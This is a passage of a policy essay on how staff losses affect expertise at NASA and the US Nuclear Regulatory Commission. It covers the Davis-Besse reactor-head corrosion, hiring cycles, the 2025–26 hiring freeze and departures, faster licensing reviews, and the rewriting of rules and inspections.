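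NASA began 2025 with more than 18,000 civil servants. In February it backed out of dismissing about 1,000 probationary employees, so it kept the kind of recruits that many other agencies lost. It then lost staff mainly through two rounds of deferred resignation. Flying's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA* (2025) put those departures at about 3,870 and projected that the workforce would shrink to about 14,000 by the start of 2026. NASA also offered early retirement, which probably attracted people with long experience.

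GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's largest projects, found little sign of damage to budgets or schedules. Of the 18 projects that were building and testing their designs, two reported new delays, adding up to two months, and three reported cost overruns, totalling $501.4 million. But Allwork.Space's *NASA Workforce Cuts Put Major Space Projects At Risk* (2026), summarising the same review, reported that 25 of 36 major projects had been affected to some degree by the loss of about 22 per cent of the civil service workforce. These projects' concerns included gaps in critical skills and possible later delays and higher costs.

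Both findings can be true. A project that loses its reviewers may stay on schedule for a while, or even run slightly faster, because fewer people are questioning the work. The shuttle flew for years after its workforce shrank, and McDonald's team wrote in 2000 that there had been no major incident. NASA may also have had some staff to spare. GAO's review came too early to show whether it did, and delays and overruns are a poor measure of whether NASA's engineers can still catch a contractor's mistake.

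Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, has praised staff for adjusting to the "departure of over 4,000 civil servants", but he also wants to rebuild. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that NASA intends to hire government employees for many roles it had outsourced to contractors. This reverses the advice of Kraft's team, which had urged the shuttle's prime contractor to hire NASA's people. NASA could regain some expertise much faster by recruiting the contractors' staff who already do the work than by training graduates. It would still need people who can judge that work independently, and an engineer who spent years on a contractor's team may at first trust former colleagues too readily.

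The money for this is uncertain. President Trump's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting NASA's funding by 23 per cent. The year before, he had proposed cutting its funding by 24 per cent and its workforce by 32 per cent, but Congress largely ignored those proposals.

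## The nuclear regulator's cycles of hiring and decline, 1975 to 2014

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects money from the companies it supervises, whereas NASA and the Defense Department pay theirs. The NRC's size therefore depends on how much nuclear industry there is to regulate. It began work on 18 January 1975, after Congress decided to separate the oversight of commercial nuclear power from its promotion. Until then the Atomic Energy Commission had done both.

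### Reviewers and resident inspectors

The NRC's reviewers decide whether a company has shown that a reactor is safe to build, to run at higher power or to keep running beyond its original licence. Testa (2009), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount*, reported that reviewing one new plant took 100,000 hours of work over 30 months, and that public hearings took another 12 months. At 1,800 hours a year, the review alone would take one person about 55 years.

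Resident inspectors work at the plants. At Davis-Besse, a single reactor in northern Ohio, the NRC planned to have two, with a senior project engineer and a branch chief supporting them from a regional office. According to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a plant's owner typically writes several hundred reports a month about problems and how to resolve them, and inspectors have time to follow up only some. Much of an inspector's skill therefore lies in picking out the few reports that matter.

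Until new inspectors earn a certificate to inspect a whole plant, they can cover only certain areas, and the senior resident inspector loses time training them. For graduates, the NRC ran a two-year programme of courses and rotations. GAO's *Retirements and Anticipated New Reactor Applications Will Challenge NRC's Workforce* (2007) found that many of the agency's gaps in critical skills took a year or more of classroom and on-the-job training to fill. Qualifying probably takes at least one to two years, since finishing a course doesn't show that someone can judge a plant independently.

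### Who pays for the regulator

Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC has to recover most of it in fees. It had to recover about 100 per cent in fiscal years 1991 to 2000, and the share fell gradually to 90 per cent by 2006. Companies pay directly for reviews of their applications and inspections of their plants. An annual fee covers costs not tied to a single plant.

The annual fee gives plant owners a reason to care how big the NRC is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 reactors evenly split $400 million a year in shared costs, so each pays $4 million. If 20 reactors close and the NRC cuts nothing, each of the other 80 pays $5 million. Their owners will then want a smaller regulator, whether or not it has staff to spare. The fee also has an advantage, because companies that pay for an agency tend to notice when it wastes money.

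### Growth after Three Mile Island, then decline

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC hired 146 inspectors and introduced stricter training for them, according to a budget history in its *Project Aim 2020*, and it hired more as its budget grew over the next two years. Meanwhile, power companies cancelled plans for about 100 plants because of rising costs, so the NRC's future licensing work was disappearing as the agency grew.

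The Nuclear Regulatory Commission averaged 3,207 full-time-equivalent staff over its first 40 years, counting two half-time employees as one. Staffing was above that average in 15 of the 25 years before fiscal year 2005, probably mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s.

By the 1990s power companies had almost stopped building reactors, and some in Congress thought the NRC regulated too heavily. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the agency, threatened deep cuts. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, told the Senate that year that the agency's budget was already the lowest in its history after inflation. Its research budget had fallen by about 80 per cent in 17 years. The agency had cut its senior managers from 220 to 185 since fiscal year 1994 and was aiming for eight employees per supervisor, a less demanding target than the one Gore's task force had set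 for the whole government.

NRC staffing reached its low around 2000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then brought extra money for security, and the agency started to grow again.

| Date | NRC staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | 2,928 | Employees |
| October 2004 | 3,110 | Employees |
| Fiscal year 2005 | 3,061 | Full-time equivalents |
| September 2006 | 3,347 | Employees |
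| February 2009 | about 3,800 | Employees |
| Fiscal years 2010 and 2011 | more than 4,000 | Full-time equivalents |

The last figure comes from Exchange Monitor. The NRC's own history implies slightly fewer, about 3,930 in fiscal year 2011.

Some evidence suggests that the decline of the 1990s did little harm. A later chairman, Meserve (2001), in *Statement of Richard Meserve*, reported that American reactors produced 88 per cent of their maximum output in 2000, up from 63 per cent in 1989. This was a real improvement, and a plant that rarely breaks down is often well run. But an owner can also raise output by putting off repairs and restarting quickly after each shutdown. The output figures look the same either way, so the NRC needs inspectors who can tell whether a plant is well run.

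### A hole in the reactor lid

The water that cools Davis-Besse's reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel head, the 80-ton steel lid on top of the reactor. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and boils away, and the acid left behind can corrode the steel.

In early March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, workers had just machined a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel in the reactor head should have held it in place, but acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold pressure, had kept the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later roughly estimated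 that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and left plenty of signs. The owner, FirstEnergy, cleaned acid off the air coolers around the reactor 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters began to collect rust, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building. The NRC's inspectors knew all this, and in their reports they described FirstEnergy's efforts to find the cause and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

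Unexplained leakage had also risen, from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but it was still below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute, so an inspector who relied on the limit would not have worried about the leak.

### Vacancies and inexperience

The NRC set up a task force to find out why it had missed all this. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes three long vacancies, which overlapped with some of the clearest signs of trouble.

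| Period | Gap in NRC staffing | What was happening at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 to June 1998 | No senior project engineer, except for one month | Refuelling shutdown, with acid on the vessel head |
| November 1998 to October 1999 | One resident inspector instead of two | Acid clogged coolers and filters, and rust appeared |
| September 1999 to May 2000 | No senior project engineer | Refuelling shutdown, with rust-coloured acid on the head |

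In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. Managers had moved staff to three other plants in the region that were in long shutdowns over safety problems. Davis-Besse had a good record, so this was a sensible use of scarce staff given what the managers knew. The site was also missing a resident inspector because the senior resident had transferred and the NRC took almost a year to complete the replacements.

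The best chance to find the hole came in April 2000, when both resident inspector posts were filled, so the vacancies do not explain why inspectors missed it. FirstEnergy's staff had found about 15 gallons of red-brown acid deposits on and around the head, and one of them said he had shown photographs to a resident inspector. The inspector did not remember the photographs but told GAO that they would not have alarmed him, because he did not know what rust and acid on the head might mean. The senior resident also knew about the deposits, but he remembered them as white crystals, thought them unimportant and did not tell his supervisor.

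He also trusted FirstEnergy. A year earlier, acid had eaten away nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse, and he had inspected the company's plans to prevent a recurrence and approved of them. He expected the company to deal with the head in the same way. The NRC never checked that FirstEnergy had carried out those plans.

GAO thought that filling the vacancies might not have made inspectors follow up the signs, and the events of April 2000 support that view. Inexperience seems to have mattered more than the vacancies. The two resident inspectors arrived at Davis-Besse uncertified, because managers preferred an uncertified inspector to an empty post. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. An inspector who knew what the rust meant could have been enough to find the hole, which an extra inspector with the same training as the others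 might well have missed.

### Knowledge that stayed in the files

The NRC as a whole knew a good deal about boric acid. It had been aware of the danger since at least 1979. In 1987 two plants found serious corrosion on their vessel heads, and an industry study concluded that acid could eat through up to 4 inches of steel a year. Davis-Besse's head was 6.63 inches thick, and the plant shut down for refuelling every two years. In the worst case, then, a leak that started just after one refuelling could remove

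4 inches × 2 years = 8 inches

before the next, which is more than the whole thickness. Yet in 1993 the NRC accepted the industry's argument that routine checks would find any leak long before it became dangerous. Nobody at the NRC tested whether the checks worked.

French regulators reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. After a nozzle leaked at the Bugey plant in 1991, they required operators to remove the insulation and inspect the reactor vessel head at every refuelling, and more often once there were signs of cracking. Many operators decided it was cheaper to replace the head than to keep inspecting it. The NRC's specialists knew about the French programme, but most thought American nozzles were less likely to crack.

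Little of this reached the people at the plant. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling had not heard of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency sends out only about six such documents a year on all subjects. Officials told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". This is close to what Collins called mismatched salience, since the inspectors did not know what to ask. In April 2000 the NRC had also changed its reporting rules so that inspectors could write up only problems of more than minor significance, and after that the leaks and the acid disappeared from its inspection reports.

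The NRC used to have an office that studied breakdowns at plants in the United States and abroad and looked for patterns. GAO had called for a systematic process of this kind in 1978, and the NRC created the office after Three Mile Island. An internal review in 1994 pointed out that some overlap was useful because a second group might catch what the first had missed. A second review, in 1998, focused on efficiency and recommended dropping several databases and reports. The NRC closed the office in 1999 to save effort and divided its work among other parts of the agency.

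Closing this office is the clearest link between the cuts of the 1990s and Davis-Besse, but it can explain only part of the failure. The office still existed in 1993, when the NRC accepted the industry's argument, and it stayed open for about the first three years of the corrosion. GAO wrote only that the closure could have made existing weaknesses worse.

### Seven more weeks

In the spring of 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of its nozzles. Cracks like these can let the pressure inside the reactor eject a nozzle from the reactor head. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. All six other reactors built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked nozzles, but FirstEnergy wanted to delay inspecting Davis-Besse until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002.

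NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse. In September they had concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and they later doubted that one as well. In late November FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February and take some precautions until then, and the NRC dropped the order. One official called the precautions "window dressing". The most useful precaution was an operator standing by to start emergency cooling by hand, but the NRC learned afterwards that the operator would have other duties.

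The NRC also estimated the risk of waiting. It put the chance of a nozzle causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year,

or about 1 in 18,500. For the extra seven weeks, the NRC's figure was 1 in 200,000. Simple proportion gives a slightly higher risk, nearer 1 in 140,000. Either figure is at least ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million in the NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's operating conditions. The calculation also ignored corrosion, and GAO's consultants thought it so uncertain that its value was questionable. NRC officials disputed that they had used this number. They told GAO that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher ones elsewhere.

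NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that the NRC's staff judged the danger correctly and that the agency shelved their advice. The staff were right about the cracks, which were about as numerous and deep as they had predicted. But when managers asked them about waiting until February, some were uneasy and none said that a nozzle was likely to come loose. Nobody involved in the decision considered that acid might be corroding the head. The NRC's inspector general thought the agency had mainly wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and it had kept so few records of its discussions that GAO could not tell who was right.

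### What the owner told the NRC

FirstEnergy gave the NRC misleading information about the reactor's vessel head. The task force compared the company's videotapes of the head with what the company had told the NRC in 2001. The NRC had seen still pictures of clean nozzles, but not the tapes that showed heavy red-brown deposits. A presentation to one of the commissioners that April said that workers had cleaned and inspected the head at earlier refuellings, but they had cleaned only part of it each time. Some of this was probably self-deception, since a staff newsletter and an internal audit also said that the head was clean. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

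GAO put most of the blame on the NRC because it did not examine FirstEnergy's role, which was still under criminal investigation. The task force examined both the company and the NRC and found both at fault.

The NRC would have found the hole seven weeks sooner if it had refused the delay. The task force thought that honest answers from FirstEnergy in the autumn of 2001 might have led to the discovery a few months sooner. If an inspector had recognised the rust in April 2000, the NRC would have found the hole almost two years sooner. If the NRC had tested its 1993 assumption, the hole might never have formed. The effect of the vacancies is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on who would have filled them.

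The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The 51 recommendations included training inspectors in boric acid corrosion and setting minimum staffing levels for resident inspectors.

### Hiring for 29 reactors

A few years later the NRC had the opposite problem. Congress passed tax incentives for new reactors in 2005, and by the end of 2006 the NRC expected 20 applications covering 29 reactors. These would be the first applications to build reactors since the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC planned to grow to nearly 4,000 people by 2010, but the share of its staff who could retire was about to double, from 16 per cent in 2006 to 33 per cent in 2010.

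The NRC hired 369 people in fiscal year 2006, 441 in 2007 and 522 in 2008, while about 200 a year left. It raised its spending on signing bonuses from $77,000 in 2004 to $979,000 in 2006. In a 2007 review, GAO judged the NRC's recruiting effective so far but thought it was too early to say whether the new hires would learn fast enough. In 2006 the NRC closed about 55 gaps in critical skills and identified 115 new ones.

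| Years worked at the NRC | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 747 (26%) | 1,013 (33%) | 1,311 (39%) |
| 6 to 10 | 274 (9%) | 265 (9%) | 371 (11%) |
| 11 to 20 | 1,059 (36%) | 983 (32%) | 802 (24%) |
| 21 or more | 848 (29%) | 849 (27%) | 863 (26%) |

The second row shows that only 274 people had between 6 and 10 years at the NRC in 2002, because it had hired so few in the mid-1990s. People with that much experience would have been the natural teachers of the new recruits. In 2002 the NRC had about 2.6 people with more than ten years' service for each one with five years or less. By 2006 that ratio had fallen to 1.3, and the NRC's largest hiring years were still to come.

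The newcomers were more experienced than the table suggests. More than half of those hired in 2006 were in mid-career, many of them from the nuclear industry, and the average age of the staff hardly changed. These mid-career hires already understood reactors, but they still had to learn how to judge a company's case as regulators.

### When the forecast failed

By February 2009 companies had filed 17 applications to build reactors. Robertson (2025), in *Launch the Next Nuclear Corps for a More Flexible Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, blames record-low natural gas prices for the fact that most of the reactors were never built, because they made nuclear power hard to sell. In 2017 the owners of two reactors in South Carolina cancelled them partway through construction, and RadWaste Monitor reported that this reduced the NRC's need for safety staff. By 2024 only two of the 29 proposed reactors,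 both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were producing power.

The NRC had meanwhile added 870 full-time-equivalent staff between fiscal years 2005 and 2011. Roughly half came in a single two-year expansion, mainly for new reactors. The rest went to security, licence renewals, inspections and other work that did arrive. Overhead rose from 27 to 37 per cent of the budget between 2005 and 2014, partly because the NRC changed what it counted as overhead.

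Critics in Congress thought the NRC had grown too big. Power Magazine quotes Representative Bill Flores, a Texas Republican, who compared 2005 with projections for 2016 and found that the agency's activity had fallen by about 38 per cent while its staff had grown by 21 per cent. His measure of activity depends on how he weighted different kinds of work, and it seems unlikely to capture the new security duties. But the NRC accepted part of the criticism, and by 2014 it thought it could manage with about 3,400 full-time equivalents in 2020.

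It does not follow that hiring was a mistake when the NRC did it. An agency whose reviewers take two years to qualify has to hire before it knows whether the work will come. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an idle reviewer costs $200,000 a year, and that lacking one holds up projects at a cost of $1 million a year. If p is the probability that the applications arrive, hiring one more reviewer pays off when

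p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 200,000,

which means whenever p is above about 17 per cent. On these figures the NRC should have hired even if it thought the forecast would probably fail. The companies that benefit are not the ones that bear the risk, though. Applicants gain from quick reviews, while the owners of existing reactors pay for most of the idle staff through their annual fees, and they were the ones with reason to complain.

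The sum also leaves out how a burst of hiring affects expertise. Experienced staff spend time training people the agency may not need, and some of that training is wasted if cuts follow. The NRC limited this risk in two ways. It planned to give about a third of the new reviewing work to contractors, whom it could drop more easily. Its managers had also worked out that most of the skills for reviewing new reactors applied to existing ones. Many of the new reviewers did get practice on real designs, because the NRC finished several reviews even though nobody went on to build the plants. In 2014, as these reviewers were becoming useful, the NRC began to plan for a smaller workforce.

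## The nuclear regulator since 2014: fewer staff and faster reviews

In 2014 the NRC began Project Aim, a plan to shrink to about 3,400 full-time equivalents by 2020, since most of the reactors it had hired for would not be built. This was a sensible response to a smaller workload, but the agency overshot. NRC slides from June 2025 list each year's departures and attrition rate, and dividing the first by the second gives the rough size of the workforce.

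| Fiscal year | Employees who left | Attrition | Staff implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 218 | 6.8% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 178 | 5.9% | 3,000 |
| 2019 | 199 | 6.9% | 2,900 |
| 2020 | 188 | 6.8% | 2,800 |
| 2021 | 181 | 6.7% | 2,700 |
| 2022 and 2023, average | 225 | 8.4% | 2,700 |
| 2024 | 210 | 7.6% | 2,800 |
| 2025 | 290 | about 10.8% | 2,700 |
| 2026, forecast in May | – | 14–15% | – |

The staff totals implied by these rates are somewhat lower than other counts of NRC staff, probably because the rates leave out some groups, such as temporary employees, but the trend is still clear. Between 2017 and 2021 the workforce fell by about 500. About 760 people left, so the NRC must have hired only about 260, or 65 a year, compared with 522 in 2008 alone. It is therefore short of people with five to nine years' experience who could teach new recruits, much as it was in 2002.

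According to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017), the NRC had issued its first strategic workforce plan the year before, but was forecasting its needs only over a two-year budget cycle. GAO warned that the agency might end up without the right number of people or the right mix of skills. A new reviewer takes about two years to qualify, so by the time such a forecast revealed a shortage, it would be too late to train anyone to fill it.

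GAO also recommended that the NRC track its employees' skills. The NRC generally agreed, and by May 2020 it had models of the skills needed for most of its core positions, so GAO closed the recommendation. But the problem seems to have persisted. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), its personnel chief, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that two years earlier the NRC could not identify everyone in the agency who had completed a given technical qualification programme.

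### A hiring drive, then a freeze

By 2023 the forecast had changed again, as companies were planning advanced reactors, many using different fuels or coolants from the existing plants. The NRC set out to hire about 400 people in a single fiscal year. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the agency was struggling to hire and keep the staff to license these designs. The agency had offered incentives for hard-to-fill jobs without evaluating whether they helped.

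The NRC was also slow to hire, taking an average of 159 days to fill a post in 2023 and 137 in 2024. In 2024, 210 people left and the agency hired roughly 277, judging from a comparison its staff made in June 2025. After two years of effort, it was growing again, but only slightly.

The second Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. The NRC could still fill a post if the job was critical to its mission, had funding, fitted the agency's workforce plans and was on a list that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had approved. The NRC explained in June 2025 that its top manager or the commissioners also had to approve each exception. Between the change of administration and August, it advertised 21 jobs. The NRC said every employee was eligible for deferred resignation, so the offer did nothing to protect scarce skills.

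Between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, 510 permanent employees left the regulator and 59 joined. That is nearly nine departures for each hire, while the administration's general rule allowed one hire for every four departures. Two-thirds of those who left retired. Deferred resignation directly explains a minority of the losses, as 112 employees took it.

Departures were also speeding up. The NRC told Congress that 290 people left in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September. Subtracting them from the 510 gives at least 220 departures in the next six and a half months. The two counts may not cover the same people, but a loss of that size fits the forecast of 14 to 15 per cent for the year.

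The latest totals come from GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), a second report with the same main title. The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, a fall of 16 per cent. Most of the net loss came from voluntary retirement.

### Who left, and why

Golder said that many of the staff who left had been at the agency for a long time and had deep knowledge. A wave of senior leaders also retired or went to industry, which created "a knowledge vacuum". The NRC gave supervisors toolkits to help them collect information quickly from departing staff. The toolkits may well have preserved a good deal of information, such as the status of a case or the location of a file, but they were less likely to capture skills that people did not know they had.

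The NRC's commissioners disagreed about how much the staff losses mattered when they testified in May 2026 at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). David Wright, who had chaired the agency in 2025, saw "a silver lining" because less experienced staff could step up and were already mentoring newcomers. Bradley Crowell replied that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and that interns and fellows could not easily replace them. He also worried about burnout.

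Both could be right about different jobs. A capable deputy may run a branch at least as well as the old chief did, but it takes longer to replace the one person who understands how a particular fuel behaves.

Ho Nieh, the chairman since January 2026, said people had left for better pay, shorter commutes and full-time remote work. The NRC had cut back remote work in 2025 on the administration's orders. Crowell said that commissioners now had to think twice before speaking because they feared the president would fire them, and that staff noticed this. President Trump had dismissed a fellow commissioner the year before.

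Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, offered the more flattering explanation that the NRC's faster licensing had helped revive the nuclear industry, which was now hiring the NRC's experts. For years, those experts had few other places to work. This makes the freeze look worse, because it left the agency little chance to compete for people just as demand for them rose.

### Powers the agency barely used

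In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress had told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and had tried to help by giving it new staffing powers. The NRC could hire people without the usual competitive process, pay them more flexibly, and award bonuses for joining or for good performance.

By July 2026 the NRC had used only the third power, paying $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, about $18,600 each. The total was about a third of what it spent on signing bonuses in 2006 alone.

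The hiring freeze partly explains this, because it limited the NRC's use of direct hiring until OPM lifted it for the agency in January 2026. NRC officials gave GAO other reasons, including a reorganisation that took effect in June and the need to work out first which skills the agency lacked. They planned to do that with a new planning tool, but had postponed the tool several times and expected to finish it between October and December 2026.

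Experts were leaving the NRC while it was still preparing to count them, which made waiting for better data before awarding special pay harder to defend than it would be in a year with few departures. GAO also found that the NRC had a plan for using the powers but no way of measuring whether they worked. GAO had made a similar criticism in 2023.

The NRC has started to rebuild. By late April 2026 another 56 permanent staff were due to start, including the largest class yet in its apprenticeship programme, and in May it was looking for about 80 more people. It has also put its records of more than 80 qualification programmes in one place, so that staff who change jobs don't have to repeat training. Staff can now skip 29 technical courses by passing an exam, which will spare experienced recruits lessons they don't need. However, an exam can test only the parts of the job that someone has written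 down.

### Faster with fewer people

The NRC has done well by the measures it publishes. It reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in under 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, although it had not approved a commercial reactor cooled by anything but ordinary water in over 40 years. It also renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, taking about half the time and money that were normal two years earlier.

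Nieh said reviewers used to spend too long on matters that had no effect on safety. On one application, staff focused on a ventilation system that was not part of the reactor's safety equipment, until managers told them to stop. He wanted the agency to "do less with less" by dropping work that contributed nothing. Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, said the NRC was changing how it licensed reactors rather than simply asking fewer people to do the old job faster.

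This is a good argument, and the NRC's critics at the hearing did not really rebut it. A reviewer who stops studying an irrelevant fan loses nothing, and the applicant saves money. But somebody has to know that the fan is irrelevant, and in Nieh's own example experienced managers made that judgement. The more an agency relies on deciding what to ignore, the more it needs people who have seen which small things turn out to matter, such as the acid in the air filters at Davis-Besse, which had looked like a nuisance.

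Artificial intelligence may also be reducing the work. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said the technology was shortening reviews while the agency tested how far it could go. Sall helps to run the programme, but her claim is plausible. A reactor application runs to thousands of pages, and software that can find every earlier decision on the same valve gives a new reviewer some of what a retired colleague would have remembered. It can also check calculations that a busy person would skip.

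But software that reads an application can work only with what the application contains. At Davis-Besse, someone would still have had to think of asking FirstEnergy for its videotapes of the reactor lid.

The NRC's reviews began speeding up before the cuts, so the gains do not show that it can manage with fewer people. Whitehouse quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" but had been improving since. The TerraPower review probably began in 2024, when staffing was at its recent peak. Better-prepared applicants, the ADVANCE Act and staff who have since left all helped to speed up reviews.

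Crowell also said that the NRC was meeting its deadlines because it was handling new designs more or less one at a time. He expected several applications for different technologies to arrive at once from fiscal year 2027, and was not sure that the agency would have the right skills. FedScoop reported that the administration's budget for that year would remove another 196 full-time posts, or 7 per cent.

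The NRC is also relying more on other people's analysis. It has drafted a rule that would let companies use data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested under its own authority. Nieh promised no "rubber stamping", but said the NRC would not repeat another department's fuel tests. Repeating them would usually be wasteful, but the NRC needs the same expertise to judge whether those tests are good enough as it does to review a company's tests. The Energy Department, unlike the NRC, is also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

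### Rewriting the rules at the same time

While losing staff, the NRC was revising most of its rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the agency to streamline licensing and rewrite its regulations. In a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They said they supported efficient, risk-based regulation but doubted that the NRC had adequately assessed how so many changes together would affect safety and security.

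A simple example shows why the combined effect matters. Suppose that the owner's own tests and the NRC's inspections each miss one fault in ten, independently of each other. Both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. One rule change makes the tests less frequent, so they miss two faults in ten, and another does the same to inspections. Staff who assess either change alone will find that it raises the figure to 2 per cent. Together the changes raise it to

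0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent.

The figures are invented, and some of the NRC's changes may not affect safety or may improve it. Assessing each rule in isolation would not show which case applies.

The senators were most concerned about radiation. In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing the requirement that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Supporters can argue that plants spend heavily to avoid doses too small to matter. But decades of decisions are based on the old principle, and many employees who knew the reasons for particular limits have retired. The commissioners have also stopped publishing their votes on draft rules, which would have recorded some of the reasons for the new rules.

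The agency is also changing its inspections. Senator Edward Markey, another Democrat, said the new oversight programme would cut inspection hours by nearly half. Nieh said the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety and security. The agency expected them to save $9 million and reduce its staffing needs by 40 full-time posts.

The NRC plans to stop running force-on-force exercises, which test a plant's guards with a mock attack, by the end of 2027. Plant owners would conduct their own instead. Markey compared this to students grading their own exams. Matthew Marzano, a commissioner who used to operate reactors, saw a conflict of interest but thought the agency might be able to manage it after more legal work. The change resembles NASA's move from oversight to insight in the 1990s.

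Most of the people GAO interviewed for its 2026 report were not worried that the loss of staff had made reactors less safe. Their view deserves weight because they follow the regulator closely and many of them did worry about its workforce. They would probably have noticed a collapse in standards, but a gradual decline in how well reviewers catch rare mistakes would have been harder to see.

### What speed leaves out

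Reviews can get faster because reviewers stop doing useless work or because they stop looking for mistakes. The NRC's dashboards record the same time saved in both cases, and it would take a long time for the difference to appear in the results of the reviews.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one application in 50 contains a serious design flaw. A careful agency catches 90 per cent of such flaws and a careless one catches 60 per cent. The chance that the careful agency gets through 20 reviews without approving a flawed design is

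(1 − 0.02 × 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

For the careless agency it is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 85 per cent.

The careless agency misses four times as many flaws but will most likely still have a perfect record after 20 reactors. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a faster review is as good as the old one. It is equally weak evidence for critics who think the old reviews were better, because nobody measured how many flaws those reviews caught either.

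Any harm would also take time to appear. A missed inspection at a running plant could matter within months, though the corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for at least four years before anyone found it. TerraPower's reactor cannot hurt anyone until it has fuel, and the company still needs an operating licence, so the NRC will have another chance to catch a design mistake. Looser rules could take even longer to cause harm, because plants run for decades.

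The shortage of qualified people will probably come before any of this. The NRC hired 59 people in the 16 months to April 2026, when at its 2024 rate it would have hired about 370. The people it didn't hire would have begun to qualify in 2026 and 2027, about when Crowell expects the applications to pile up. Weaver told senators that newcomers are not fully qualified even after an 18-month training programme.

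Some nuclear jobs take much longer to learn. At Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington state that the Energy Department is cleaning up, some federal project directors need up to ten years to qualify. Officials there told GAO that someone with two to five years at the site could still count as a "new hire", according to Exchange Monitor. Expertise can reach its lowest point years after a hiring freeze ends, as in the first section's invented agency.

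### Signs to look for

The earliest warning signs would appear in the workforce, such as empty resident inspector posts, inspectors working without full certification, and specialities that depend on one person. All three can be counted now, and the first two were present at Davis-Besse. The NRC's new planning tool should be able to show them if managers keep it up to date.

The next sign would be work that does not get done. *GAO*, an American Nuclear Society article on staffing at the Energy Department's clean-up office, quotes GAO's 2024 finding that shortages had contributed to missed safety inspections, cost overruns, delays and accidents such as fires and radiation leaks. Missed work has become harder to use as a measure at the NRC, because an agency that halves its planned inspection hours can complete every inspection on its list and still see much less.

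For the same reason, a fall in violations would mean little. It would be more useful to know how problems are first found. If plants, foreign regulators or equipment failures increasingly reveal faults in things NRC staff had recently inspected or approved, the staff are probably missing more. Errors found during construction would provide a similar check on design reviews. The most direct test would be for a second team to repeat a sample of reviews without seeing the first team's answers.

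Complaints from workers are a poor guide to the quality of supervision on their own, because they seem to depend much more on the amount of work at a site. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists safety concerns that people at each plant have reported. At Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan that is returning to service, the number rose from 1 in 2022 to 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. At the two new Vogtle reactors, it fell from 29 in 2022 to 2 in 2026 as construction ended.

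Objections from the NRC's own staff might be more informative. Employees can formally refuse to agree with a document they have worked on, and the senators asked Nieh for all such refusals. But the number of refusals could rise because decisions are getting worse or because the agency is making more of them, and it could fall because staff agree or because they are afraid to object. Nieh said he asked technical staff to share their disagreements before major votes and did not find them reluctant.

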